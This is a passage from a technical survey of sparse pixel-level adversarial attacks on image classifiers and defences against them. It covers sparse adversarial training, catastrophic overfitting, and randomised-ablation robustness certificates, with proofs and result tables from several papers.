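The KL divergence measures how far the second set of class probabilities is from the first. For example, suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 on the attacked one. The sAT loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and does not depend on the clean image. The sTRADES loss is 0.22 + 6 × 0.19, or about 1.38. Most of it comes from the second term, which measures the disagreement between the two predictions, while the first term maintains accuracy on clean images.

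Three changes to sPGD made a large difference in training. The figures are for sTRADES on CIFAR-10, under sparse-AutoAttack (sAA) with k = 20.

- The trainer picks the projected or the unprojected gradient at random for each batch. This gave a robust accuracy of 61.7%, against 41.5% with only the projected gradient and 39.4% with only the unprojected one.
- The training attack may change 120 pixels, six times the budget in the test. Training with 20 pixels gave 34.0%, and training with 200 gave 55.5%.
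- The attack waits until its mask has stayed the same for ten steps before it draws new random scores. With the usual three steps, Zhong and Liu measured 51.7%.

The large training budget probably helps because a short attack rarely finds the worst 20 pixels, but is more likely to include many of them when it picks 120. Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that the training attack's pixels overlapped more with those sAA chose as the training budget grew.

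The next table gives clean accuracy and robust accuracy under sAA, in percent. The CIFAR networks are ResNet-18s or a close variant, and the others are ResNet-34s. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | k | Standard training | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.9 / 0.5 | 86.4 / 57.4 | 89.8 / 71.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 93.9 / 0.0 | 84.5 / 36.2 | 89.8 / 61.7 |
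| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 74.3 / 0.1 | 67.0 / 41.6 | 70.9 / 50.2 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 200 | 83.0 / 0.0 | 86.2 / 61.2 | 84.8 / 75.8 |
| GTSRB | 600 | 99.9 / 0.3 | 99.8 / 85.4 | not reported |

On the CIFAR datasets, sTRADES lowers clean accuracy by about four points. On ImageNet, sAT appears to raise clean accuracy, but the test set had only 500 images, so the difference is 16 images and may be due to chance. The budgets of 200 and 600 pixels are only 0.4% and 1.2% of an ImageNet image, whereas 20 pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image.

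### When training misleads its own attack

Training can lower the loss by removing adversarial examples or by gradient masking, which keeps sPGD from finding the ones that remain. The loss is equally low in both cases.

Both things seem to have happened. Sparse-RS breaks far more images than sPGD on the sAT and sTRADES networks, a sign of masking. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also compared how often single swaps succeed partway through a search. Gradient-guided swaps lowered the margin 2.1 to 4.6 times as often as random ones on nine networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes, but only 0.6 to 0.9 times as often on the two sparse-trained networks.

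GRS is the strongest single attack now available against sAT and sTRADES. Combined with sAA, it still leaves 31.9% of images unbroken on sAT and 56.3% on sTRADES. GRS alone leaves at most 12% unbroken on each of the nine other networks, so much of the gain from sparse training remains under these attacks.

Networks trained with sTRADES are more vulnerable when the changed pixels are concentrated in one place. In tests by Zhong and Liu, one 5 × 5 patch reduced the accuracy of an sTRADES network to 26.7%. The patch's 25 pixels exceed the test budget of 20, but the training attack could change up to 120, so it could have found such patches and evidently seldom did. Training on 5 × 5 patches instead raised the accuracy to 55.9%.

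### Training with a single attack step

With 20 attack steps, each weight update takes roughly twenty times as much computation as in ordinary training. When Zhong and colleagues (2025) cut the training attack to one step, robust accuracy at k = 20 fell from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES and from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT. The drop to 0.0% is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes robust to the weak attack used in training but not to stronger ones.

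One such sAT network correctly labelled 77.5% of clean images but 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack. The attack probably raised accuracy by leaking the true label. It uses that label to compute its gradient, so the network can learn to infer the label from the altered pixels.

With ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, catastrophic overfitting comes from the size of the step. The network resists the full perturbation but errs on a smaller one in the same direction. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this explanation holds for sparse attacks by shrinking the perturbations to between 10% and 80% of their size. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, although the network misclassified every image under sAA. The overfitting came instead from the choice of pixels, which hardly overlapped with those sAA chose. A one-step attack starts from a random set of pixels and has no later steps in which to replace bad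 choices.

This explains why remedies that work for other norms fail against sparse attacks. Five of them, including one that aligns the gradients of clean and attacked images, left robust accuracy at 0.0% or 0.1%. Letting the attack change more pixels during training improves its choice of pixels but makes training unstable. With a budget of 120 pixels, one-step sAT had a clean accuracy of 32.5% and still no robustness.

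Zhong and colleagues also blame a rough loss surface. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations for two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Under their smoothness assumptions, the gradients of the training loss at the two sets differ by at most

A·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B·‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C,

where A, B and C are constants of the network. The first term vanishes as the weights come together, but the second need not, because the worst pixels can change abruptly. With the usual training limits on CIFAR-10, two sparse perturbations can be 26.8 apart in ℓ2 distance. The maximum is 6.9 for ℓ1 perturbations, 3.5 for ℓ∞ and 1.0 for ℓ2.

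An upper bound cannot show that the surface is rough, so the measurements are stronger evidence. The gradients produced by a one-step attack and a many-step attack differed by 15.8 when the attacks could change a single pixel, and by less than 0.001 for each of the other three norms. But only the network trained against sparse attacks had suffered catastrophic overfitting, which may have caused part of this difference.

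The proposed method smooths the loss in two ways. Soft labels replace the single correct answer with a set of probabilities, here a running average of the network's own past predictions. A trade-off loss combines the losses on clean and attacked images. sTRADES already does both, since it uses its prediction on the clean image as a soft label for the attacked image. The method also adds random sparse noise to the images before the attack. The table shows robust accuracy in percent after one-step training.

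| Loss | Alone | With averaged labels | With averaged labels and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAT | 0.0 | 29.3 | 43.8 |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6 | 30.3 | 39.2 |
| sTRADES | 31.0 | 61.4 | 63.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the averaged labels. Zhong and colleagues prove that any soft label can only lower their bound on how fast the loss changes with the weights. But ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability, left robust accuracy at 0.0%, so a smoother loss can't be the whole explanation. It also seems to matter that the averaged labels come from the network's own predictions.

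The best one-step method trained in 50 minutes and reached 63.0% robust accuracy, while the original 20-step sTRADES took five and a half hours and reached 61.7%. A fairer comparison is 20-step sTRADES with the same additions, which reached 65.5%, 2.5 points above the one-step method. The additions lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% for the original sTRADES to about 82%, with either one or 20 steps. On the 100-class ImageNet, one-step training reached 72.4% robust accuracy after 44 hours, and the improved 20-step version reached 77.8% after 360 hours. The gap was wider on small traffic-sign images with k = 12, where the best one-step result was 67.8% and the best 20-step result was 77.6%.

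The choice of network can matter more than the number of steps. The same one-step method reached 78.6% on CIFAR-10 with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, but only 58.9% with a Swin transformer.

Gradients also seem less misleading on the one-step network. The better version of sPGD left 67.2% of images unbroken and Sparse-RS left 65.4%, a gap of about two points, compared with twenty for the original sTRADES. But *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested GRS only on the original sAT and sTRADES networks, so GRS may still lower the figures for these newer networks.

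### Whether robustness carries over between norms

Training against bounded changes gives some protection against sparse attacks, but the protection fades quickly as the budget grows. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Zhong and Liu's sAA tests. The sTRADES results come from a separate network for each budget.

| Trained against | Clean | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
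| Nothing | 93.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ changes (four networks) | 84.6–92.4 | 22.6–25.0 | 11.3–13.0 | 5.3–6.7 |
| ℓ2 changes (four networks) | 89.8–95.2 | 30.6–43.8 | 13.8–25.5 | 4.9–14.1 |
| ℓ1 changes (two networks) | 76.2–80.7 | 43.2–45.9 | 28.0–29.0 | 16.8–16.9 |
| Sparse changes (sTRADES) | 89.8–90.3 | 71.6 | 63.7 | 61.7 |

The ℓ1-trained networks do best among those not trained on sparse attacks, probably because the ℓ1 limit, unlike the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, lets the training attack completely recolour a few pixels. On the 100-class ImageNet with k = 200, an ℓ1-trained network kept 16.6% accuracy under attack, against 61.2% for sAT.

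Weak transfer also occurs with attacks that are not sparse. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (2019) reports that no ℓ1 adversarial example in its tests lay inside the ℓ∞ ball, and no ℓ∞ example lay inside the ℓ1 ball. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves guarantees for small changes but notes that they do not extend to sparse changes, because in the worst case a change to one coordinate can be large enough to cause substantial error.

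Conversely, no one has measured whether sparse training with sAT or sTRADES protects against small changes to every pixel. Zhong and his co-authors tested these networks only with sparse attacks, including patches and rows. The linear classifier with evenly spread weights gives some reason to doubt that it does, since resisting changes to a few pixels gives that classifier no extra protection against ℓ∞ changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that training against stronger elastic distortions, which bend the image, can even reduce robustness to other kinds of change.

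## Randomised ablation and its certificate

Randomised ablation can prove that changing a limited number of pixels will not change an image's predicted label, whereas an adversarially trained network may withstand every known attack and still fail against a new one. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify many copies of an image, each with nearly all of its pixels hidden at random, and return the label that gets the most votes. An attacker who changes eight pixels can influence only the copies in which at least one of them is visible. If the winning label has a large enough majority, those copies are too few to change the result.

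Randomised ablation is a form of randomised smoothing, which turns any classifier into a vote over randomly altered copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to every pixel and obtain guarantees against changes of small ℓ2 size. A sparse attacker can make much larger changes. Ablation removes the value of a hidden pixel, so the size of the attacker's change to that pixel has no effect.

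### Labelling an image from 45 pixels

An ablated copy of an input x with d coordinates keeps the values of a uniformly random set T of e coordinates and replaces every other coordinate with a symbol, NULL, meaning "no information". The base classifier f labels one ablated copy at a time. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability, over the choice of T, that f gives the copy the label i. The smoothed classifier g returns the label with the largest pᵢ(x).

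On MNIST, where d = 784, Levine and Feizi used e = 45, so each copy shows less than 6% of the image. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, too many to run a neural network on each, so in practice the vote uses a random sample.

A network takes numbers as input, so NULL needs a numerical code. Zero already means black in the usual encoding, so Levine and Feizi double the number of channels. A grey value s becomes the pair (s, 1 − s), which makes black (0, 1), white (1, 0) and mid-grey (0.5, 0.5), while NULL is (0, 0). The two numbers for any shade add up to 1, so NULL is at ℓ1 distance 1 from every shade. Colour pixels get six channels instead of three.

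A simpler code, which fills the hidden pixels with the average pixel value of the training set, worked almost as well. When Levine and Feizi used it, accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median certificate from 8 pixels to 7. On CIFAR-10 the median stayed at 7. They explain that few real pixels have the average value, so the network can still detect which ones are missing. The proof holds for either code because the filler is the same for every image. If the filler were the average of the attacked image, hidden pixels could influence the copy and the proof would fail.

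Levine and Feizi trained the base classifier on ablated images, with the same e as in the test. To save time, they kept the same pixels visible in all images in a batch. On CIFAR-10, the base classifier overfitted badly. With e = 75, it correctly labelled 99.3% of ablated training images but only 74.1% of ablated test images, even though it never received a complete image and probably never received the same ablated copy of an image twice. Voting raised accuracy, and the smoothed classifier correctly labelled 78.3% of the test images.

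Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had already used pixel dropping as a defence in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*. Removing 90% of the values at random lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.9% to 81.1%, or to 83.0% when the removal rate varied during training. They tested the defence with a gradient attack that could change 3% of the pixels. At high removal rates, a classifier that averaged its output over ten copies and rejected uncertain inputs did about as well under attack as on clean images. But this result only measures robustness against one attack, which resembles PGD0, and later attacks outperformed PGD0 by a wide margin.

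### Why a few pixels control only some of the votes

Suppose x′ differs from x in a set D of k coordinates. Levine and Feizi prove that, for every class i,

|pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e)/C(d, e).

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The proof compares the copies of x and x′ that have the same pixels visible.

1. Either T contains no coordinate of D, or it contains at least one.
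2. If it contains none, x and x′ agree on every visible coordinate and have NULL everywhere else. The two copies are identical, so f gives them the same label. These draws of T therefore contribute the same amount, a, to pᵢ(x) and to pᵢ(x′).
3. The other draws contribute some amount b to pᵢ(x) and b′ to pᵢ(x′). Both b and b′ lie between 0 and the probability that T contains a coordinate of D.
4. The difference between pᵢ(x′) and pᵢ(x) is b′ − b, which cannot exceed that probability in either direction.
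5. Of the C(d, e) equally likely sets, C(d − k, e) avoid D. The probability that T contains a changed coordinate is therefore exactly Δ, and it is smaller if the attacker changes fewer than k.

For example, suppose an input has five coordinates, each copy shows two of them, and the attacker changes one. There are ten possible copies, and the changed coordinate is visible in four, so Δ = 0.4. If all ten copies vote for the correct label, the attacker can change at most four votes, and the label still wins by at least six votes to four. If only nine vote for it, the attacker may be able to force a tie. If the attacker changes two coordinates, only three of the ten copies show neither, so even a unanimous vote does not guarantee that the correct label wins.

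The proof makes no assumptions about f, so it works for networks of any size and design. It also doesn't depend on the range of the coordinates, so even an unbounded change, which would fool a linear classifier, affects only the copies that show it.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses the same ratio for language model prompts, counting tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of pixels. The proof holds only if hidden tokens have no effect on the output, so the method gives them exactly zero attention.

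### How large the majority has to be

If pᵢ(x) > 0.5 + Δ, then pᵢ(x′) > 0.5 for every x′ within k changes of x. No other class can then have as large a share, so g(x′) = i. The method therefore needs only one probability, measured at x, and does not have to search through the possible supports and values.

The ratio in Δ is easiest to compute as a product:

C(d − k, e)/C(d, e) = (1 − e/d) · (1 − e/(d − 1)) · … · (1 − e/(d − k + 1)).

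Each factor is the chance that one more changed pixel is hidden, given that the previous ones are. For MNIST with e = 45, the first factor is 739/784, or 0.943, and the later ones are slightly smaller.

| Changed pixels k | Δ | The top class's probability must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.112 | 0.612 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.711 |
| 8 | 0.378 | 0.878 |
| 11 | 0.480 | 0.980 |
| 12 | 0.511 | 1.011 |

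An image can be certified against eight changed pixels only if the base classifier gives the winning label to at least about 88% of the image's ablated copies. With twelve changed pixels, more than half of the copies include at least one of them, which pushes the required share above 100%. This condition therefore cannot certify an image against more than eleven changed pixels, even with a perfect base classifier.

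Every choice of e has such a ceiling. Since the product is at most (1 − e/d)ᵏ, Δ can stay below 0.5 only if k is less than about 0.69 · d/e. Halving e roughly doubles the ceiling but gives the base classifier less information. For a budget of 25 pixels on MNIST, the size of a 5 × 5 patch, e could be at most 21. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a separate smoothing defence for attackers who can change only one such patch.

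Requiring a majority is stricter than necessary when the opposing votes are divided among many classes. Suppose the correct digit has a probability of 0.46 and each of the other nine has 0.06. The condition above certifies nothing, because 0.46 is less than 0.5. But an attacker can lower the correct digit's probability by at most Δ and raise another digit's by at most Δ, so the correct digit still wins if the gap of 0.40 is larger than 2Δ. On MNIST with e = 45, this holds when the attacker changes up to three pixels.

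Levine and Feizi also prove this second condition but do not use it in their experiments. It requires upper bounds on the probabilities of all rival classes that hold simultaneously. With 1,000 classes, this can make each estimate so conservative that the advantage disappears. The second condition also doesn't change the ceiling, because the gap between two class probabilities can't exceed 1.

### Estimating the vote from a sample

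To estimate pᵢ(x), Levine and Feizi borrow the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues.

1. Label 1,000 random copies of x and note the most frequent label, i.
2. Label 10,000 new copies and count how many get the label i.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound, a number that exceeds the true pᵢ(x) with probability at most α. Levine and Feizi use α = 0.05.
4. The certified radius is the largest k for which this bound is still greater than 0.5 + Δ. If the bound is not even above 0.5, abstain.

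The second step needs new copies because the most common label in the initial 1,000 may have come first partly by luck, which would inflate its count.

The sample size matters most for images near the threshold. To certify a prediction on MNIST against changes to eight pixels, the winning label needs about 88.4% of the votes from 10,000 ablated copies. With 100 copies, it would need 94%, because the estimate is less precise.

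Extra samples hardly raise the ceiling, however. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is α raised to the power 1/n. That is 0.970 for 100 copies, enough to certify ten pixels, and 0.9997 for 10,000, enough for eleven. Gaussian smoothing has no fixed ceiling, since its certified radius keeps growing as the bound approaches 1, but the radius grows slowly with the number of samples. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of four times the standard deviation of the noise takes about 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence.

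With α = 0.05, the procedure may overestimate pᵢ(x) on up to one image in twenty. Most overestimates don't invalidate the certificate, because the true probability is usually still high enough to support it. Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications with 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, and the median certificates did not change.

The main practical drawback is the amount of computation. Certifying one image takes 11,000 runs of the base classifier, so certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes 110 million. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph for about 100,000 runs of a ResNet-50 on one GPU. At that speed, 11,000 runs would take about 12 seconds. A prediction without a certificate can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed only 0.15 seconds per photograph, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs,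 compared with 1% with 10,000 copies.

The number of samples required remains a problem for smoothing methods in general. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that needs fewer samples and is calibrated on unlabelled images. In their ImageNet experiment with Gaussian noise, this reduced the number of model runs per image from 2,000 to 51, and the share of certified images from 70.1% to 56.1%. The guarantee is also weaker, because it limits how often the test approves a prediction that an attack has changed, on average over future inputs, but does not cover any particular image.

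Ablation seems to fit this scheme poorly. The calibration has to account for the largest increase in error an attack could cause, which with ablation is Δ, however low the error is on clean images. On MNIST with e = 45, Δ is already 5.7% for a single pixel, more than the 5% error rate that Zargarbashi and colleagues allow in that experiment.

### The ideal vote and the sampled one

The certificate applies to g, the vote over all possible copies. With 95% confidence, g gives the same label to every image within k changes of x. The guarantee holds for the whole ℓ0 ball if the lower bound for pᵢ(x) is correct, so the confidence stays at 95% however many of these images an attacker tries.

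A deployed classifier can't compute the ideal vote, so it estimates the result from perhaps 10,000 fresh ablated copies of each image. It returns the leading label if the lead is statistically significant and abstains otherwise. If only two labels get any votes, the winner needs about 5,100 of the 10,000. The probability that the classifier returns a different label from g is at most 5%.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit abstention, even within the certified radius. A well-chosen change might leave the correct label with only 50.1% of the ideal vote. That label still wins the ideal vote, but the classifier, which estimates the vote from samples, will usually abstain.

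They suggest certifying a larger margin instead. If the correct label must keep at least 52% of the ideal vote under an eight-pixel attack on MNIST, the required probability on the clean image rises from 0.878 to 0.898. A classifier that samples 10,000 copies would then abstain at most about 2% of the time.

The classifier receives only the possibly attacked image x′, not the original x. The ℓ0 distance is symmetric, so a certificate of k pixels for x′ also shows that x has the same ideal label if the attacker changed at most k pixels. But the attack can shrink this certificate. Even if every copy of the clean image gets the correct label, changing eight pixels may lower that label's probability to 0.62, which is enough to certify only two pixels.

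An attacked image is guaranteed a certificate of k pixels only if the probability on the clean image exceeds 0.5 + 2Δ. On MNIST with e = 45, this is possible only for k up to four. Certified accuracy, the usual measure, does not reflect the loss of certificates under attack, because it is the share of clean test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate for at least k pixels.

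### Certificates and accuracy in the 2019 experiments

The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. A median certificate of 8 means that at least half of all test images are classified correctly and certified against any change to eight pixels. Misclassified images count as having no certificate. The ceiling is the largest k for which Δ is below 0.5.

| Dataset | e | Pixels visible | Accuracy | Median certificate | Ceiling |
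|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 2.6% | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| MNIST | 45 | 5.7% | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 100 | 12.8% | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 2.4% | 68.4% | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 7.3% | 78.3% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 14.6% | 85.2% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 1.0% | 52.8% | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.0% | 61.0% | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 4.0% | 62.5% | 11 | 17 |

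The best medians are 8 pixels on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. On MNIST, an ordinary convolutional network reaches about 99.1% accuracy, only 2.4 points more than the ablated classifier. Without ablation, the same network design reaches 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet, about 15 points more than with ablation in each case. The ImageNet figures come from only 400 photographs and could be off by several points.

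The base classifier limits the certificate when e is small, because it mislabels too many copies, and the ceiling limits it when e is large. On CIFAR-10 with e = 150, the median certificate equals the ceiling, so a better base classifier could not raise the median. The ceiling also limits the certificates of correctly classified ImageNet photographs, which have medians of 63, 33 and 16 pixels for the three values of e, against ceilings of 69, 34 and 17. For at least half of these photographs, the base classifier therefore labels almost every copy correctly, even though each copy keeps at most 4% of the pixels.

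The ImageNet median over all photographs is lower because the classifier gives 39% of them the wrong label or none at e = 1,000. That median, 16 pixels, is low for a correctly classified photograph, since about 82% of those reach it.

These budgets are below those in most attack experiments. On CIFAR-10, attacks on robust networks usually change 20 pixels, which is above the ceiling for every setting in the table except e = 25. That setting has an accuracy of only 68.4%, and fewer than half of its images have a certificate for even seven pixels. The sTRADES network is far more accurate on clean images and may also do better under attack, but it has no guarantee. On ImageNet, the usual budget of 50 pixels can be certified at e = 500. About a quarter of all photographs have a correct label and a certificate for at least 63 pixels, although the accuracy on clean photographs is only about 53%.

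In 2019, these certificates were already larger than those from a concurrent method that replaces pixels with random values instead of hiding them. Later work produced larger certificates by tightening the calculation and then by choosing the visible features deliberately instead of at random, as *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) describes.

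### Attacking the certified classifier

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier to get an upper bound on its robustness. They used Pointwise, a label-only attack from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). Gradient attacks don't apply directly, because the smoothed classifier counts labels, and the count doesn't change smoothly with the input.

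Each query took 10,000 runs of the base classifier, so restoring 100 pixels one at a time took a million runs. Levine and Feizi therefore attacked only 275 images, with ten random restarts per image, and kept the smallest change found for each. They counted an abstention as a success for the attacker.

The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool the ablation classifier. For comparison, Levine and Feizi quote medians of 9 for an ordinary network, 4 for one trained against ℓ∞ changes, and 16.5 and 22 for two classifiers by Schott and colleagues that compare an image with learned models of each digit.

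Ablation's lead over those two classifiers is uncertain. The 2018 preprint by Schott and colleagues lists medians of 22 and 36.5 for what appear to be the same two designs, also under Pointwise with ten restarts, which would put one of them ahead of ablation. If the models did not change between versions, the lower numbers are more reliable, because a successful attack with fewer pixels shows that the model is vulnerable even if another attack failed.

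Together, the certificate and the attack suggest that the classifier's true median robustness on MNIST lies between 8 and 31 pixels. This range is approximate because the 8 comes from the whole test set and applies to the ideal vote, while the 31 comes from 275 images and applies to the sampled vote. Some of the attacked images made the classifier abstain even though the correct label was still slightly ahead, so changing the ideal vote's result might require altering a few more pixels.

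The gap also gives some idea of how pessimistic the bound is about individual copies. The bound assumes that the attacker controls the label of every copy in which a changed pixel is visible, which is about 85% of copies when 31 pixels are changed. If nearly all copies of the clean image had the correct label, the attacker needed to change the labels of somewhat less than half of all copies to reach a tie. Many copies with a visible changed pixel therefore kept the correct label, at least under the changes that Pointwise found.

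A better attack might cause more of the images to be misclassified with fewer pixels. Pointwise can change more pixels than necessary, and it doesn't use the vote shares, which a score-based attack such as Sparse-RS could use to guide its search. The figure of 31 may therefore reflect the limits of Pointwise as much as the robustness of the classifier, and we can't determine from this experiment how much of the gap is due to a weak attack and how much to a loose certificate.

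Ablation can guarantee half of the MNIST test images against 8 changed pixels, nearly as many as the 9 that Pointwise needs to fool an unprotected network on half of them. Levine and Feizi call their certificate tight because these two numbers are close, but the numbers describe different classifiers, so their closeness doesn't show that the certificate is tight.

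## How tight the certificate is, and other ways to randomise an input

On MNIST, randomised ablation guarantees half of the images against eight changed pixels, while the attack that Levine and Feizi tried had to change a median of 31. The certificate is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from the same vote shares without assuming something about the base classifier. *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) showed this by constructing, for every larger budget, a base classifier that produces those vote shares on the clean image and still lets the attacker win or force a tie.

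### The worst possible base classifier

Suppose an attacker changes k pixels of an image x to produce x′. Jia and colleagues sort the ablated copies of the two images into three regions.

- Region A holds the copies that only x can produce, because they show at least one changed pixel with its old value.
- Region B holds the copies that only x′ can produce, because they show at least one changed pixel with its new value.
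- Region C holds the copies that both images can produce, because every changed pixel is hidden.

All copies of an image are equally likely, so a copy of x falls in A with probability Δ, the chance that at least one changed pixel is visible. A copy of x′ falls in B with the same probability. Either copy otherwise falls in C.

Let p be the winning label's share of the votes on x, and q the runner-up's. To find the base classifier that loses the most, Jia and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about the best way to test one hypothesis against another. The lemma ranks outcomes by how much more likely they are under the first hypothesis than under the second. Here the hypotheses are that a copy came from x and that it came from x′. Copies in A rank highest, so the worst classifier places as many of the winning label's votes there as will fit, and the rest in C. The attack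 wipes out the votes in A and leaves the label with p − Δ. The runner-up's votes all lie in C, where they survive, and it also collects every vote in B, for a total of q + Δ. The winning label is safe if

p − Δ > q + Δ.

Levine and Feizi had already proved by a simpler argument that this condition is sufficient. The new result is the converse, that if the condition fails, there is a base classifier for which the attack succeeds or forces a tie.

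In the earlier example, there are five coordinates, two are visible in each copy, and one is changed. If nine of the ten copies vote for the correct label, the worst classifier places four of those votes in A, which fills it, and the other five in C with the one opposing vote. After the change, the correct label and its rival have five votes each, a tie that no proof using only the vote count can rule out.

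The stricter condition from 2019, p > 0.5 + Δ, is the same inequality with q = 1 − p, so it is the best possible condition when only p is known. The theorem of Jia and colleagues shows that the ablation certificate is tight for the top label, apart from a small rounding step. This contradicts *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020), which describes ablation as giving up tightness for speed.

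The worst-case classifier gives the correct label to every copy that shows a changed pixel's old value, and the rival label to every copy that shows a new one, whatever else is visible. A trained network is unlikely to behave like this, which may explain part of the gap between 8 and 31 pixels. To certify robustness to more changed pixels, one must either know more about the base classifier, which Jia and colleagues leave to future work, or randomise the input differently.

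### Where the gain over the 2019 certificate comes from

Jia and colleagues improve on the 2019 experiments in two ways. First, they round the bounds on the vote shares. Every vote share is a whole number of copies divided by C(d, e), so they can round a lower bound on p up to the next multiple of 1/C(d, e), and round an upper bound on q down. On MNIST with 45 visible pixels, there are about 4 × 10⁷³ copies, so rounding moves a bound by less than 10⁻⁷³. They report a negligible difference on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet too.

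The second is to estimate the runner-up's share instead of assuming that one rival has all the remaining votes. This requires bounds that hold for all classes at once, which Levine and Feizi feared would be too loose with many classes. But with 100,000 copies per image, a vote share of 0.9 and 99.9% confidence, allowing for 1,000 classes lowers the bound by only about 0.002.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 500 images from each dataset, with e = 50 on CIFAR-10 and e = 1,000 on ImageNet. In the last two rows, the guarantee is only that the true label stays among the three labels with the most votes.

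| Labels returned | Randomisation | CIFAR-10, k = 1 | CIFAR-10, k = 5 | ImageNet, k = 1 | ImageNet, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaussian noise | 11.8 | 0.0 | 22.6 | 0.0 |
| 1 | Random replacement | 18.8 | 0.0 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| 1 | Ablation, compared with one half | 70.4 | 61.0 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| 1 | Ablation, compared with the runner-up | 74.6 | 63.6 | 63.4 | 60.8 |
| 3 | Gaussian noise | 24.4 | 0.4 | 32.6 | 9.0 |
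| 3 | Ablation | 88.6 | 78.0 | 74.0 | 69.2 |

Comparing with the runner-up adds two to four percentage points. On ImageNet at five pixels, the gain is 11 of the 500 images. When Jia and colleagues gave the 2019 method the same estimates of the vote shares, it matched their method in every column, so the whole gain comes from the estimates.

Gaussian noise does badly because the ℓ2 radius it certifies is too small. Recolouring five pixels can move an image by an ℓ2 distance of √15, about 3.9, but the highest noise level in the comparison certifies at most 3.8, even when all 100,000 noisy copies are classified the same way.

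### Keeping a label among the top three

A service that returns several labels can give a stronger guarantee about each of them. Suppose it returns the m labels with the most votes. To push the correct label off the list, an attacker has to give m other labels at least as many votes as the correct one. Each copy in region B can vote for only one label, so the gain of Δ is divided among those m labels.

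Let q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ qₘ be the m largest vote shares among the rivals. Jia and colleagues prove that the correct label stays on the list if, for at least one t between 1 and m,

p − Δ > (q₁ + … + qₜ + Δ)/t.

The right-hand side is the highest average that the t weakest of these rivals can reach, so at least one of them must end at or below it.

For example, five changed pixels on ImageNet give Δ = 0.096. Suppose the correct label has 30% of the votes, three rivals have 15% each, and the rest is spread thinly. The attacker can reduce the correct label to 0.204 and raise any single rival to 0.246, so the correct label may lose first place. But any two rivals can average at most (0.30 + 0.096)/2 = 0.198. At least one of the three must therefore stay below the correct label, which remains in the top three.

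For m = 1 the radius is exactly tight. For larger m, the worst classifier would have to divide copies among several competing labels in exact proportions, which a finite number of copies doesn't always allow. Jia and colleagues therefore rule out only radii that exceed theirs by more than one pixel.

### Hiding values or replacing them

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, keep each coordinate with probability κ and otherwise replace it with a random different value. Their certificate is also tight, but for this noise, and the table shows how much smaller it is. Tightness only means that no larger certificate can be proved for a given kind of noise from the same information about the classifier, so the difference must come from how well the base classifier performs under each kind.

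Random replacement doesn't show the base classifier which values are genuine. Levine and Feizi estimated how much information this loses for an image of 150,528 channel values, each with 256 levels. With κ = 0.1, random replacement needs a vote share of 0.596 to certify robustness to one changed value. At the same vote share, ablation can leave 14,521 values (9.6%) visible. At 8 bits each, these give 116,168 bits about the original image. A copy with random replacements keeps slightly more of the original values on average but contains only about 50,590 bits about the image.

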